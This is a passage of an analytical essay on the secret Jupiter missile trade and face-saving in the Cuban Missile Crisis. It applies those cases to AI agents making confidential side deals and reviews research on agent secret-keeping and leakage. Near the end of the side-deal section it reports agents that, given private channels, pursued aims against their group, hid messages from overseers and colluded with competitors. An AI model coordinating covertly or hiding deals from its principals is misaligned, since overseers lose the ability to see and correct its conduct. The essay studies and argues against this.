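The promise probably did not cause Khrushchev's decision to withdraw, but it did take Turkey out of the public negotiations. His reply on Sunday dropped the demand about Turkey that he had made publicly on Saturday, and he explained in the confidential letter that he had done so because of the wish Robert Kennedy had passed on. Without the promise, he might have agreed in principle to withdraw and then haggled over Turkey for days, while American planes flew over Cuba and Soviet crews finished their launchers.

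Kennedy also could not have known whether Khrushchev needed the promise. In the invented numbers, the promise left Kennedy worse off by 2. If a war would have left him worse off by 1,000, the promise was worth making as long as it reduced the chance of war by more than 0.2 percentage points.

### What the secrecy cost

Turkey had no say in a trade of missiles on its own soil. According to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, McNamara raised their removal with the Turkish defence minister, İlhami Sancar, only in mid-December, and presented it as modernisation. Sancar worried that removing them would leave his country in "a condition of 'aloneness'". The Americans also wanted to withdraw the Jupiters in Italy, because removing only the Turkish ones would have looked suspicious. When the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and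 McNamara in January 1963 whether there had been a deal with Moscow, both denied it. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome that month and found that almost everyone he talked to believed there had been one. So the Kennedys lied to allies, many of whom had guessed the truth, but an unprovable suspicion still did less damage to NATO than an announcement would have.

The secrecy also made the promise harder to keep. In November, State Department officials who did not know about the promise argued that the missiles were important symbols for the alliance and should stay in Turkey, or at least be removed later, and Rusk could not tell them why that was impossible.

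The secrecy probably did the most harm by teaching a false lesson. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (National Security Archive, 2022), officials who did not know of the trade credited an "integrated use of national power" in the Pentagon's study of the crisis with forcing the Soviets to back down. Khrushchev, who knew the terms, told Novotný that "mutual concession" had brought victory. Lyndon Johnson, who became president thirteen months later, was not among the nine U.S. officials who knew of the trade. Peter Kornbluh, who directs the National Security Archive's work on Cuba, argues that the cover-up kept a generation of scholars, policymakers and even presidents from fully understanding how the two leaders had avoided a nuclear war.

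It is hard to say how much this affected later leaders' decisions. When Johnson escalated in Vietnam, he may have believed that steady pressure had worked in Cuba and would work again. But McNamara, Bundy and Rusk all knew about the trade and still supported the escalation. The Pentagon officials were also partly right, since Khrushchev was ready to withdraw the missiles under pressure before anybody had promised him anything about Turkey. Their mistake was to leave out the concessions, including the public promise not to invade Cuba, which they did know about.

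### What held Washington to an unwritten promise

On 30 October, Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that he could offer only his word as a guarantee. He suggested that Dobrynin could ask Rusk and Thompson, who would confirm the understanding. He also cited a precedent from Thailand, where President Kennedy had sent about 5,000 troops in May 1962. In June, after a private appeal from Khrushchev through Bolshakov, the president had agreed orally to withdraw some of them, and he had kept that promise.

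A record like this gives a leader something to lose. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) summarises the political scientist Anne Sartori's argument that a state's threats are more believable because it needs a reputation for honest bargaining. The same should apply to promises. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that they might need his "solitary diplomacy" several more times, and a broken promise over Turkey would have made it useless. But such a reputation exists only among the few people who know about the promise, so Kennedy could have broken his word without any other government noticing.

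Khrushchev's other protection was that he could reveal the trade. Without a signed letter, people might not have believed him, particularly after the Soviet lies about Cuba. But an unwritten promise is much safer to accept when the other side would lose little by keeping it, because even a weak threat can then be enough. With the same invented numbers, Kennedy would lose 2 by removing the missiles and 40 if everyone believed that he had traded them away. If he broke his promise and Khrushchev revealed the trade, even a 10% chance that people believed it would mean an average loss of 4 for Kennedy, which is more than the 2 he would lose by keeping his word.

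Either side could have hurt the other by revealing the promise. Bundy had warned that any Soviet reference to the assurance would cancel it, so Khrushchev had a reason to stay silent until the Americans removed the missiles in 1963. He kept the secret for the rest of his time in power because he wanted more private dealings with Kennedy and had to consider Castro. Castro later spoke of the humiliation of being treated as "some type of game token", and a public trade of the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey would have been hard to describe any other way.

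Kennedy seems to have felt bound by the promise. In late December he asked McNamara what the government was doing to remove the Jupiters, and McNamara wanted the removals to begin by 1 April 1963, a few days after the five months ran out. Some of Kissinger's Italian hosts took that date as a clue to the secret.

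## Whether AI agents could make confidential side deals

Kennedy hid his promise to remove US missiles from Turkey from American voters and the Turkish government, but he and Khrushchev both knew what they had agreed. A side deal like this is a part of a settlement that the parties keep out of its published terms. AI agents already make ordinary deals for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models spent a week bargaining for both buyers and sellers in a marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff. Whether agents could also make side deals depends mostly on who they want to hide the deals from.

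In the software bill example, the hospital group offers 50,000 dollars and the supplier wants 60,000. The supplier could accept 50,000, but twenty other customers are disputing their bills, and each would demand another 10,000 off if it learned of the discount. So the two agents agree on a published settlement of 60,000 and privately agree that the supplier will give the hospital group free technical support next year, which will cost the supplier 10,000.

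| Audience | Who did not know in 1962 | Who might not know about the credit |
|---|---|---|
| The public | American voters | The supplier's other customers |
| Allies and other third parties | Turkey, Italy and the rest of NATO | An insurer that refunds the hospital group's software costs |
| The agent's own principal | Nobody, since both leaders knew | The managers of either firm |
| A regulator or auditor | Congress | The firms' accountants |

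Firms often keep terms from the public, and most objections to secret deals between AI agents concern the last two rows. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) draws on American agency law, which requires a human agent to be loyal, stay within its authority, keep the principal's confidences, and be candid and diligent. Under these duties, a billing agent should keep the credit secret from other customers but must tell its own firm, to which it owes candour.

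Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, train models to protect their principals' secrets, but they put safety, the welfare of third parties and legal duties to disclose above confidentiality. They did not test cases of compulsory disclosure, so their results do not show whether a model trained to keep secrets would still answer an auditor. They think this needs a separate test.

### A private channel

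The argument that AI agents can make confidential side deals assumes that two agents can talk privately, that neither will reveal the terms afterwards, and that each can check, without alerting outsiders, that the other has kept its side. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met these conditions. They talked in Kennedy's office, the few colleagues who knew kept quiet, and Washington explained the withdrawal of its missiles from Turkey as modernisation.

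AI agents would have trouble keeping a channel private because somebody owns the computers they run on. Bottazzi and Park (2026) point out in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (an LLM is a large language model) that when people delegate a negotiation in the usual way, the principals can read every message in the logs, whether or not the agents reach a deal. Robert Kennedy could hand Khrushchev's letter back to Dobrynin, but the supplier's agent cannot take back a message that the hospital group's server has stored. Even in 1962, Dobrynin's cable survived as a record.

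If both principals know about a side deal, the agents' logs pose little risk to its secrecy unless a principal publishes them or a hacker gets in. The logs would expose a deal that the agents wanted to hide from their own principals, which is a good reason to keep logs. The people who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face relied on transcripts of what the agents had written.

### How well language models keep secrets

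Language models often reveal information they were told to withhold. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 200 negotiations, each among three to seven agents, on matters such as power lines and university admissions. Each agent had some private facts, was told which ones not to reveal, and faced penalties for revealing them. Another model then read the transcript and judged whether it could infer each fact. GPT-5 leaked 25% of the facts, Claude Opus 4.1 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51%. Most of these leaks were hints, and GPT-5 revealed only 5% of the facts in full. Without the instruction to withhold them, GPT-5 leaked 35%.

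Those agents had a common goal, but *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants against a dishonest agent. Each assistant was arranging a trip, an insurance policy or a house purchase with a provider's agent, which slipped requests for private data into the conversation and gave plausible reasons for them. Across 611 such attacks and seven models, between 37% and 88% succeeded, depending on the model, and more capable models leaked more.

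Liu measured how much an agent loses by leaking its principal's limit. Seventeen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, handled consumer disputes against a scripted opponent that exploited whatever it learned. They revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of the disputes. A simple rule-based agent won 70% of the available gain, but none of it after Liu added one sentence stating its limit. The opponent was harsher than today's models, which often fail to use a limit they know, so a real leak might do less harm.

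Newer models seem to do better, although the tests differ too much for a close comparison. Huang and colleagues had another model read each reply and try to reconstruct the private facts, giving more weight to the more damaging ones. By this measure, replies from Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11% of the private information on average, and replies from GPT-5.5 leaked 19%. They then trained small models against a model that tried to reconstruct the facts in this way, rewarding progress on the task and penalising leaks. Leakage from one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 37% to 6%, and it also did slightly better at its tasks. When the trained models still failed, it was usually because they added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for.

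Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, are less hopeful. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone. Li and Shi tested 13 models and found that nine leaked in about 12% of trials, while three leaked in 3% but refused their own principal's reasonable requests about two-thirds of the time. Better prompts and further training reduced one fault but worsened the other, so they concluded that the trade-off is built in. That conclusion now looks too strong, because Huang and colleagues ran one of their small trained models on the same test, and it leaked slightly less and refused far less than before training.

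A model can also give a secret away by avoiding it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote stories while keeping a particular word secret, and a guesser chose between two options for the word. The guesser was right 78% of the time about stories by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% by chance. When GPT-5.4 had instructions to avoid everything associated with the word, the guesser was right only 9% of the time, so picking the option the guesser rejected would have been right 91% of the time.

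None of these experiments exactly tests a side deal. They measure what an agent leaks to the other participants in the talks, but the hospital group already knows about the credit, and the two agents have to keep it from everyone else. The simplest protection is for the supplier not to mention the credit to the agent that deals with its other customers. Rusk protected the Turkish promise this way, but as a result his own officials argued against the withdrawal.

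How reliable the agents have to be depends on what a leak would cost. If the supplier would recover 25,000 dollars in court, it gains 25,000 from a settlement that is really worth 50,000. If the credit becomes known, the supplier loses 200,000 to its other twenty customers. The deal is then worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below 12.5%. An agent that reveals the secret in one reply out of a hundred has an 18% chance of revealing it within twenty replies, which is too high.

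A side deal is hardest to keep secret when somebody asks about it directly. When the Italian prime minister asked in 1963, Kennedy and McNamara lied to him. An honest agent can only decline to answer, and Li and Shi advise it to decline without naming the subject, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is one. The supplier's agent would have to give every customer the same answer about private terms, including customers who have none. If it declined only when it had something to hide, customers would soon notice.

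Discretion does not have to make an agent dishonest. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model before and after training. At most 3.1% contained false or misleading statements, and training did not markedly change the rate. But Li and Shi cite Anthropic's own documentation, which reports that training Claude Opus 4.7 to stand up to hostile agents contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier for others to cheat.

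### What outsiders can see

The hospital group can easily check the credit, since its staff will notice whether the supplier answers their calls, and nobody else is watching. But if two coastal states secretly agree to pull back their patrol boats, anyone with radar can see them do it. Kennedy had the same problem with the Jupiter missiles, and needed a cover story for their removal.

Software makes such disguises less reliable, because observers can use it to search thousands of transactions for patterns. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent that bargains over health insurance for a woman with a private budget of 3,000 dollars. The agent never states the figure, but the insurer can work it out from how the agent's offers change. Encryption does not help, because the offers themselves reveal the budget. Adding randomness to the offers cut the accuracy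 of such guesses by 43–50%, and 90% of the negotiations still succeeded.

The supplier could randomise the credit in the same way, by starting the support on an unpredictable date, but the hospital group would then have trouble telling a random delay from a broken promise. A side deal works best when only the beneficiary can see the promise being kept, as with the credit, or when the party keeping it has another believable reason for its actions.

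### Bargaining inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner read or change it. It can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) worked out in *NDAI* how AI agents could bargain inside such an environment. In their example, an investor will not pay for an idea until the inventor describes it, but after hearing it he can use it without paying.

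1. Both sides choose whether to use the sealed environment. If either refuses, they are back to bargaining without protection.
2. The inventor gives her agent the idea, and the investor gives his agent a maximum price.
3. Inside, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over how to divide its value.
4. The investor's agent makes an offer or leaves. The inventor's agent checks the offer against the agreed division, then accepts or leaves.
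5. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either leaves or time runs out, it deletes everything.

Suppose an idea is worth 100,000 dollars if the investor backs it and 40,000 if the inventor develops it alone. Without the hardware, the inventor keeps the idea secret and makes 40,000. With it, the agents split the extra 60,000 equally, so she gets 70,000 and the investor gets 30,000. Stephenson and colleagues derived this result in theory and did not test it experimentally.

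The two firms could use the same arrangement to explore a side deal. If the talks failed, neither would remember what the other had suggested. But deletion protects the hospital group only when talks fail. If its agent admits that the group would pay 58,000 dollars, the supplier's agent can immediately ask for that much, and the hardware doesn't prevent this. The inventor is safe because both agents follow a fixed rule for dividing the gain. The firms would have to agree on such a rule before the talks.

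Each side must also trust the maker of the chip and whoever has physical access to it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) puts the loss of speed on NVIDIA's secure processors at no more than 7%, but warns that sealed environments are not immune to attack. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to read it. If each breach has a probability *p* of detection, and a provider that takes part loses *C* when the others or the authorities find out, the providers have no reason to conspire over a secret worth up to

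$$kC\,\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^k}$$

With a 50% chance of detection and a loss of 1 million dollars, one provider can safely hold a secret worth 1 million dollars, and three together can hold one worth 21 million. (The line before the formula in the paper gives a different expression for the chance of detection, which does not lead to this limit.) The formula assumes that the loss deters providers, but it would not deter a company whose own government had ordered it to open the box. A state bargaining over a fishing ground would have to fear such an order.

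An attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is free of mistakes, so each side needs somebody who can read the code. Each side also has to trust its own agent's judgment, because nobody can step in during the talks. Setting a maximum price limits the damage from an agent's errors. In one of Stephenson and colleagues' examples, an investor who sets a cap still profits when his agent's errors are 50% larger than he could tolerate without one.

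The agents also have to recognise when they are safe. Bottazzi and Park asked ten models to answer an investor's questions about an invention, 2,000 times in all, and varied what they told the models about security. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Bottazzi and Park simulated the checks and did not run the talks in secure hardware.

| What the model read about security | Average disclosure |
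|---|---|
| The talks are not in secure hardware | 0.30 |
| The talks are in secure hardware | 0.45 |
| The same claim, and a check confirms it | 0.47 |
| The same claim, and a check contradicts it | 0.09 |

On average, a claim with no check increased disclosure almost as much as a claim that passed one, so a dishonest agent might need only to make the claim. The models also differed widely. When the check succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much as before, but GPT-4o disclosed 71% less. All ten models disclosed less when the check failed.

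In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, in which players win by forming alliances, Bottazzi and Park found that agents with protected talks formed fewer and weaker alliances. They suspect the agents did not understand the protection, which is plausible but untested. The firms could have an ordinary program, rather than the model, verify the attestation and give the agent its secrets only if the check succeeds.

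### Who should be allowed to know

Private terms can settle disputes that public terms cannot. If the law forbade private terms, the supplier and the hospital group would go to court, and the supplier would be 25,000 dollars worse off. The other customers would gain nothing from the ban, because the supplier would then offer the credit to nobody. The insurer, however, loses money directly because of the secrecy, since it refunds costs based on a 60,000-dollar settlement that really cost the hospital group 50,000.

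The case for letting agents hide terms from their own principals is much weaker. Liu found that 48% of the agreements across the 17 models broke at least one duty to the principal. Principals are also unlikely to spot a bad deal from its results. Liu notes that in Anthropic's trials with its own employees, better models got better prices, but the employees did not notice the difference.

A private channel can also change what agents do. *Colosseum* (2026) reports that once otherwise harmless agents had such a channel, they sometimes began, without being told to, to pursue an aim against their group's goal. AI agents may also hide messages from the people who oversee them, and *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) warns that this kind of coordination can be hard to detect. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*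 (2026) offers a more reassuring result. Its agents could enter an unfair secret arrangement with a competitor only if both accepted, so a single model that refused blocked most of the alliances that others wanted.

A few cases show where a sensible rule might draw the line.

| Private term | Who knows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier gives the hospital group 10,000 dollars' worth of support | Both firms and an auditor | Allow |
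| The same credit, while an insurer refunds the published price | Both firms and an auditor | Allow only if the insurer knows too |
| Each agent will go easy on the other in next year's talks | Only the two agents | Forbid |
| Neither firm will report a software fault that loses patient records | Both firms | Forbid |
| Two coastal states will keep their patrol boats five miles apart for a month | Both governments and a few legislators | Allow, with a date for publication |

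The agreement to go easy on each other would be wrong even if it led to good settlements, because each agent would be giving away something that belongs to its principal. The same goes for an agent that bargains for itself, since nobody has authorised it to keep any secrets. In the case of the lost records, the principals' consent makes no difference, because the patients bear the harm and the regulator exists to protect them.

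Current confidentiality tests would not separate these cases. To illustrate a private fact, Juneja and colleagues describe a chairman who supports a grant because he expects a personal donation in return. Their scoring treats a hint of this as a leak, so an agent with a perfect score on such items would help hide a bribe.

Even the credit that both firms and an auditor know about has problems. The auditor may leak it. If that adds a 2% chance of a leak, it costs the supplier 4,000 dollars on average, which the supplier can afford out of a gain of 25,000. A bigger problem is that agents could make thousands of such deals a day. Suppose the auditor reads one in a hundred and an improper term earns a firm 5,000 dollars, which it forfeits if caught. The fine would have to exceed 495,000 dollars to make cheating unprofitable, and a small supplier might go bankrupt instead of paying it. The auditor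 would do better to read more of the deals with small firms, or to have software pick out the suspicious ones.

Stephenson and colleagues' program, which runs on secure hardware, sends its result only to the two sides. The sides could agree on a version that also sends the terms to a named auditor, and the attestation would prove to the auditor that this version was running. The final terms would not show whether one agent had threatened or deceived the other. The program would have to keep a sealed transcript to show that, and an inventor would hardly want it kept after talks had failed. Keeping it only when the agents reach a deal seems a fair compromise, although there would then be no record of a threat that ended the talks.

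Kennedy's promise would have failed this test, because Congress did not know about it. If he had been required to tell a few senators on the night of 27 October, ten days before the elections, he might not have made it. A rule that gave him until the following summer would have let him remove the missiles from Turkey before telling them. But senators like Stennis, who suspected a trade, would then have learned they were right, and Kennedy would have had to rely on his political opponents to keep the secret.

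## Saving face, for leaders and for AI agents

A leader who makes a concession in secret loses little face, because few people know about it. Kennedy agreed in secret to remove the American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev could not hide the removal of 42 missiles from Cuba, so he needed public terms he could defend, and Kennedy had good reason to help him find them.

### What face is

Face is the standing a party has in the eyes of others, which it can lose by being seen to yield. The sociologist Erving Goffman's 1955 essay "On Face-Work" examined it in everyday encounters. A person takes what Goffman called a line, an account of who he is and what is going on, and keeps face as long as the people around him can go along with it. They usually try to, because its collapse embarrasses everyone present. Khrushchev's line was that he had armed Cuba to protect it from an invasion. He could keep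 at least some face if he withdrew the missiles while that account still made sense.

Schelling used "face" differently in *Arms and Influence* (1966), to mean what other governments expect a country to do rather than its worth or honour. He thought face in this sense was "one of the few things worth fighting over". Most political scientists now call it a reputation for resolve. Barry O'Neill's *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999) brought honour, face and insults into game theory by looking at what the members of a group believe about one another's beliefs. On this view, private suspicion alone does not destroy a leader's face. Many Italians suspected in January 1963 that Kennedy had traded away the missiles in Turkey, but they could not treat it as something everybody knew, and his standing survived.

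Face is easy to confuse with three other things a leader can lose by giving way.

| | Whose opinion matters | Does a secret concession damage it? | Does the damage depend on an earlier public stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Anyone watching | No | No |
| Reputation for resolve | Future opponents | Yes, with the opponent who received it | No |
| Audience cost | Voters, allies or colleagues who can punish the leader | No | Yes |
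| Pride | The leader's own | Yes | No |

Two of these came up in one telephone call on the night of 24 October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between the President and Ball, October 24*. Ball worried about showing resolve, and said that unless the navy made an issue of the first ship, "they will think in Moscow that we have chickened ..." Kennedy was thinking about how he would look to everyone else. He expected his correspondence with Khrushchev to be published, and wanted to answer the latest letter with a sympathetic appeal.

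Pride mattered more to Khrushchev. Morgan describes the Jupiter missiles as an insult to Khrushchev's self-respect that he often mentioned to colleagues, and says he wanted Kennedy to put up with missiles close to home as he had to. The secret promise to remove the Jupiters could satisfy his pride, but it did not help him save face because he could not tell anyone outside a small circle.

### How face can close the bargaining range

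In the seabed example, A would accept any share above 40 and B would let A have anything up to 70. Suppose both leaders have promised their voters the whole seabed, so that agreeing to any division costs A's leader 15 and B's leader 20 in lost standing. If fighting carries no such cost, A now needs more than 55, and B will let it have no more than 50. No division suits both, although a fight would still destroy 30. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two losses of face, A's share must satisfy

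$$pV - a + h_A < x < pV + b - h_B$$

and a settlement exists only when $h_A + h_B$ is less than $a + b$.

A face-saving term lowers $h_A$ or $h_B$ without changing how the sides divide the seabed. If a neutral body proposes the division, and each leader then loses only 5 by accepting it, both sides will accept any share between 45 and 65. But if B expects A to boast of a victory, $h_B$ rises and B may refuse a division it would otherwise accept. Schelling similarly argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a bargainer who wants a concession should find the other side a reason for making it that does not look like weakness, even if he gets less credit himself.

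### Whether public promises bind leaders

A leader may want to put his standing at risk to make a threat believable. Suppose he would lose 10 by letting a rival keep an island and 25 in a war, so the rival has no reason to believe his threat to fight. If he promises on television to recover the island and would lose another 20 by breaking the promise, he would lose 30 by backing down. He would then rather fight, and the rival knows it. A leader who is unwilling to fight will avoid making the promise, so making it is also evidence that he is willing.

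James Fearon modeled this in his 1994 article "Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes". In the model, the audience cost grows for as long as the public crisis lasts, and if neither leader gives way in time, both reach a point where they would rather fight than back down. A leader whose audience can punish them more is less likely to back down, so Fearon suggested that democracies are better at making credible threats.

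His critics accept the logic but find few leaders in this position. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in a 2011 article subtitled "A Penny, Not a Pound", argued that leaders rarely make threats too clear to back out of, and that voters care more about whether they like a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. In 2012 Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had decided any of them.

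Survey experiments give Fearon some support. Michael Tomz found in 2007 that Americans disapproved more of an imaginary president who made a threat and then backed down than of one who stayed out altogether. But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president lost much less approval if he said he had backed down because of new information.

The evidence from 1962 mostly favours the critics. On the first day of the crisis, Kennedy told his advisers that in September he should have said the United States did not care about missiles in Cuba. He evidently felt constrained by his earlier warning. But he said that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks, which sounds more like concern about Khrushchev's next move than about voters. Robert Kennedy later wrote that he and his brother agreed the president would have been impeached if he had not acted. That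 is a fear of voters, but their anger would have been about the missiles, and might have been just as strong if he had never issued a warning.

### The public terms as face-saving

The published settlement gave Khrushchev several things to say for himself, and gave Kennedy one.

| Term | What it let a leader say |
|---|---|
| The assurance against an invasion of Cuba | Khrushchev: the missiles had done their job |
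| Supervision by the United Nations | Khrushchev: he had agreed to neutral inspectors, not American ones |
| No admission that the weapons were offensive | Khrushchev: he had told the truth about their purpose |
| No mention of Turkey | Kennedy: he had traded nothing under threat |

The assurance mattered most because it fitted the reason Khrushchev had always given for arming Cuba. Kennedy gave up less by offering it than its prominence suggests, since he had not decided to invade. On the third point, Khrushchev chose his words carefully in his reply of 28 October. He ordered the removal of the arms "you describe as offensive", which left him free to describe them differently.

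Khrushchev had to justify the settlement both to the world and to the Presidium, the dozen or so men who could remove him. Sorensen recalled in 1989, in remarks published by the National Security Archive, that President Kennedy thought it would help Khrushchev if he could tell the Presidium that the missiles in Turkey were coming out. That gave Khrushchev a slightly better explanation for his colleagues than he had for the public.

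Kennedy also tried not to gloat. In a statement on 28 October he welcomed Khrushchev's "statesmanlike decision". According to Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, the president told his officials not to give interviews or make statements that claimed a victory. The memoir is unreliable about Turkey, but this part is consistent with the president's public statements. The restraint did not last, as Rusk's remark about blinking and the magazine article that mocked Stevenson soon showed.

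In private, Kennedy saved face at Khrushchev's expense. When he telephoned Eisenhower that day, he denied any deal over Turkey, and Eisenhower called Khrushchev's step "a very, I think, conciliatory move", according to the History News Network. Because of this denial, Eisenhower thought Khrushchev had given up more than he really had.

### Who was not spared

Nobody had prepared an explanation for Castro, who had accepted the missiles at great risk and learned of their removal from the news. He responded with five demands: that the United States end its economic blockade, its subversion, the raids by exiles and its flights over Cuba, and that it leave its naval base at Guantánamo. U Thant flew to Havana on 30 October to ask him to admit UN inspectors. *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009), a study of Thant's part in the crisis, reports that Castro called inspection an invasion of Cuba's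 sovereignty and would not let Thant leave even one or two aides behind.

Thant did get Castro to agree to return the body of the U-2 pilot, and to cut from a coming broadcast the passages that attacked Khrushchev for accepting inspection. But the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to inspections that only Castro could allow, and he could not allow them without looking like the superpowers' subject. Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, cite a report by Raymond Garthoff that Cuban soldiers apparently surrounded the missile sites and Soviet troops took up defensive positions, though nothing further seems to have happened. Consulting Castro would have taken little time compared with the weeks of negotiation that his refusal caused, but Khrushchev thought he could not wait.

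The Chinese government accused Khrushchev of adventurism for sending the missiles and of capitulation for withdrawing them. When his colleagues removed him from power in October 1964, one of them, Dmitry Polyansky, drafted charges that included Cuba. He complained that the Soviet Union had had to accept every American demand and even let American aircraft inspect its ships, and that its prestige had suffered. The Presidium had other grievances, including the harvests, repeated reorganisations and Khrushchev's manner, so the crisis was probably not decisive. But the extra reason Kennedy had provided was meant for these same men, and it did not protect Khrushchev once they wanted him gone.

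### Yielding to the United Nations

Khrushchev had called the quarantine a gross violation of the UN Charter. Welch and Blight point out that he could hardly order his ships to respect it without looking weak to hard-liners in Moscow, to the Cubans and to the Chinese. But he could do what the UN asked.

Almost half the UN's members, most of them not allied with either superpower, had urged Thant to step in. On the afternoon of 24 October he sent Kennedy and Khrushchev identical appeals to suspend the arms shipments and the blockade for two or three weeks while they talked. The Soviet ambassador to the UN, Valerian Zorin, rebuked Thant for not condemning the blockade. The Americans objected that the appeal did not ask the Soviets to stop building the missile sites. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called it "a very dangerous message".

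At about 11:15 that night, Kennedy saw how he could use Thant. He told Ball he wanted a way for the Soviets to stop their ships "without looking like they completely crawled down". Dorn and Pauk reconstruct what followed.

1. Shortly before midnight, Ball passed the idea to Stevenson at the UN, and Stevenson got Thant out of bed.
2. At 2 a.m. Rusk cabled Stevenson the points he wanted Thant to make.
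3. At 10:30 a.m. on 25 October Stevenson handed Thant a typed page. It suggested that Thant express concern about a clash at sea and the hope that Soviet ships would keep away from the quarantine line for a limited time. It also suggested that he express confidence that the Americans would then avoid a confrontation.
4. At 2:26 p.m. Thant sent the appeal to Khrushchev, almost word for word, as his own. He sent Kennedy a matching one.
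5. The next morning Khrushchev's acceptance arrived. He had ordered his ships to stay out of the area "as you recommend", though he insisted that this was temporary.

Thant also asked that US ships "do everything possible to avoid direct confrontation", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the exchange. Kennedy agreed at once, on condition that the Soviets complied. Each leader could now say that he was holding back at the request of the UN. Kennedy also had a reply to Thant edited to remove a phrase about giving the parties time, because it might look as if he had accepted a pause, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McGeorge Bundy and Ball, October 25*.

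Stevenson told the Senate in 1963 that Thant's intervention had led Khrushchev to divert his ships. But Khrushchev had ordered the ships carrying missiles to turn round a day and a half before Thant's first appeal. The appeals gave Khrushchev a public reason for a retreat he had already begun and a way to hold back the remaining ships. They also restrained Kennedy, who told Macmillan on the evening of 25 October that he did not want to sink a ship while Thant was arranging for the Russians to stay away.

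Khrushchev may have used Thant in the same way. On 26 October Thant pressed Stevenson and Rusk to guarantee Cuba's territory in exchange for the removal of the missiles. Thant said he got the idea from a speech by the Cuban president, Osvaldo Dorticós. The historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow think a Soviet official in New York, probably from the KGB, may have suggested it to Thant, but this is unconfirmed.

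A go-between of this kind needs standing of his own. Thant could refuse a request, as he did when Stevenson asked him to delay his first appeal. If newspapers had found out that Stevenson had supplied the second appeal, Khrushchev would have looked as if he were obeying Kennedy. The Americans also valued Thant for asking questions they did not want to ask themselves. Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, later said that they never expected Castro to agree to inspection, but that it was "important that the question be put and that it not be put by us".

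### The Cordier ploy

Kennedy's reserve plan on 27 October was to have Thant propose a public trade of the missiles in Cuba and Turkey. This would have let Kennedy save face by accepting his own proposal "laundered through Thant", as the National Security Archive describes it.

The story depends entirely on a letter that Rusk wrote to James Blight on 25 February 1987. Rusk wrote that he dictated a statement to Cordier, who was to give it to Thant only after a further signal, which never came. When scholars and former officials heard the letter at a meeting in Florida that March, the old advisers "were astonished", according to Ball in the Los Angeles Times' *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*.

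There are several reasons for caution:

- By Rusk's account only Kennedy and Cordier had shared the secret. Kennedy died in 1963 and Cordier in 1975, so nobody could confirm it.
- Nobody has produced the statement. Dorn and Pauk found Stevenson's typed page in the UN's archives, but for the Cordier ploy they rely on later recollections.
- Rusk wrote that the Jupiters "were coming out in any event", although Kennedy had not ordered their removal before the crisis. His memory may therefore have tidied the events.
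- Rusk told the newspaper that the trade was one of several options, along with a tighter blockade, and that Kennedy would not necessarily have used it at once.

The story is still probably true. The plan fits what Kennedy said on tape that day about the trade being fair, and he had given Thant words to say two days before. It is much less certain that he would have given the signal. When the news broke in 1987, Barton Bernstein, who had written about the Jupiters, prefaced his comment with "if it was in fact Kennedy's strategy".

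The ploy would also have given less cover than the appeal of 25 October. Nobody outside the two governments had linked that appeal to Washington, but by the evening of 27 October it was public that Khrushchev had demanded the trade and that Turkey had rejected it. If Thant had proposed the trade on Monday, Kennedy could have said that he was answering the UN, but the Turks would still have felt sold out. Rusk said in 1987 that such things would have been unimportant compared with nuclear war. If he was right about Kennedy, the televised demands of 22 October had not trapped the president, which again supports Fearon's critics.

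### What face could be for an AI negotiator

An AI agent can be seen to yield, but it isn't obvious that anyone loses standing when it does. The person behind the agent might, or the model itself. It's also possible that nobody does, and the agent only behaves as if it had something to lose.

Saving face is easiest to arrange for the person an agent represents. Suppose the hospital group's director has told her board that she will not pay more than 50,000 dollars of the software bill, and the supplier wants 60,000. The agents could agree to reduce the bill to 50,000, and the hospital group could buy 10,000 dollars' worth of staff training that it needs anyway from the supplier. Both terms would be public and truthfully described, and the director would have kept her word.

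To find this term, the supplier's agent has to know what she promised. If the hospital group's agent tells it, the supplier's agent will wonder whether it is bluffing, since any agent can claim that a promise binds its director. Minutes of the board meeting, dated before the talks, would be better evidence. This is Fearon's mechanism on a small scale, and his critics' doubts apply too, because the board may not mind if she breaks the promise to get a good deal.

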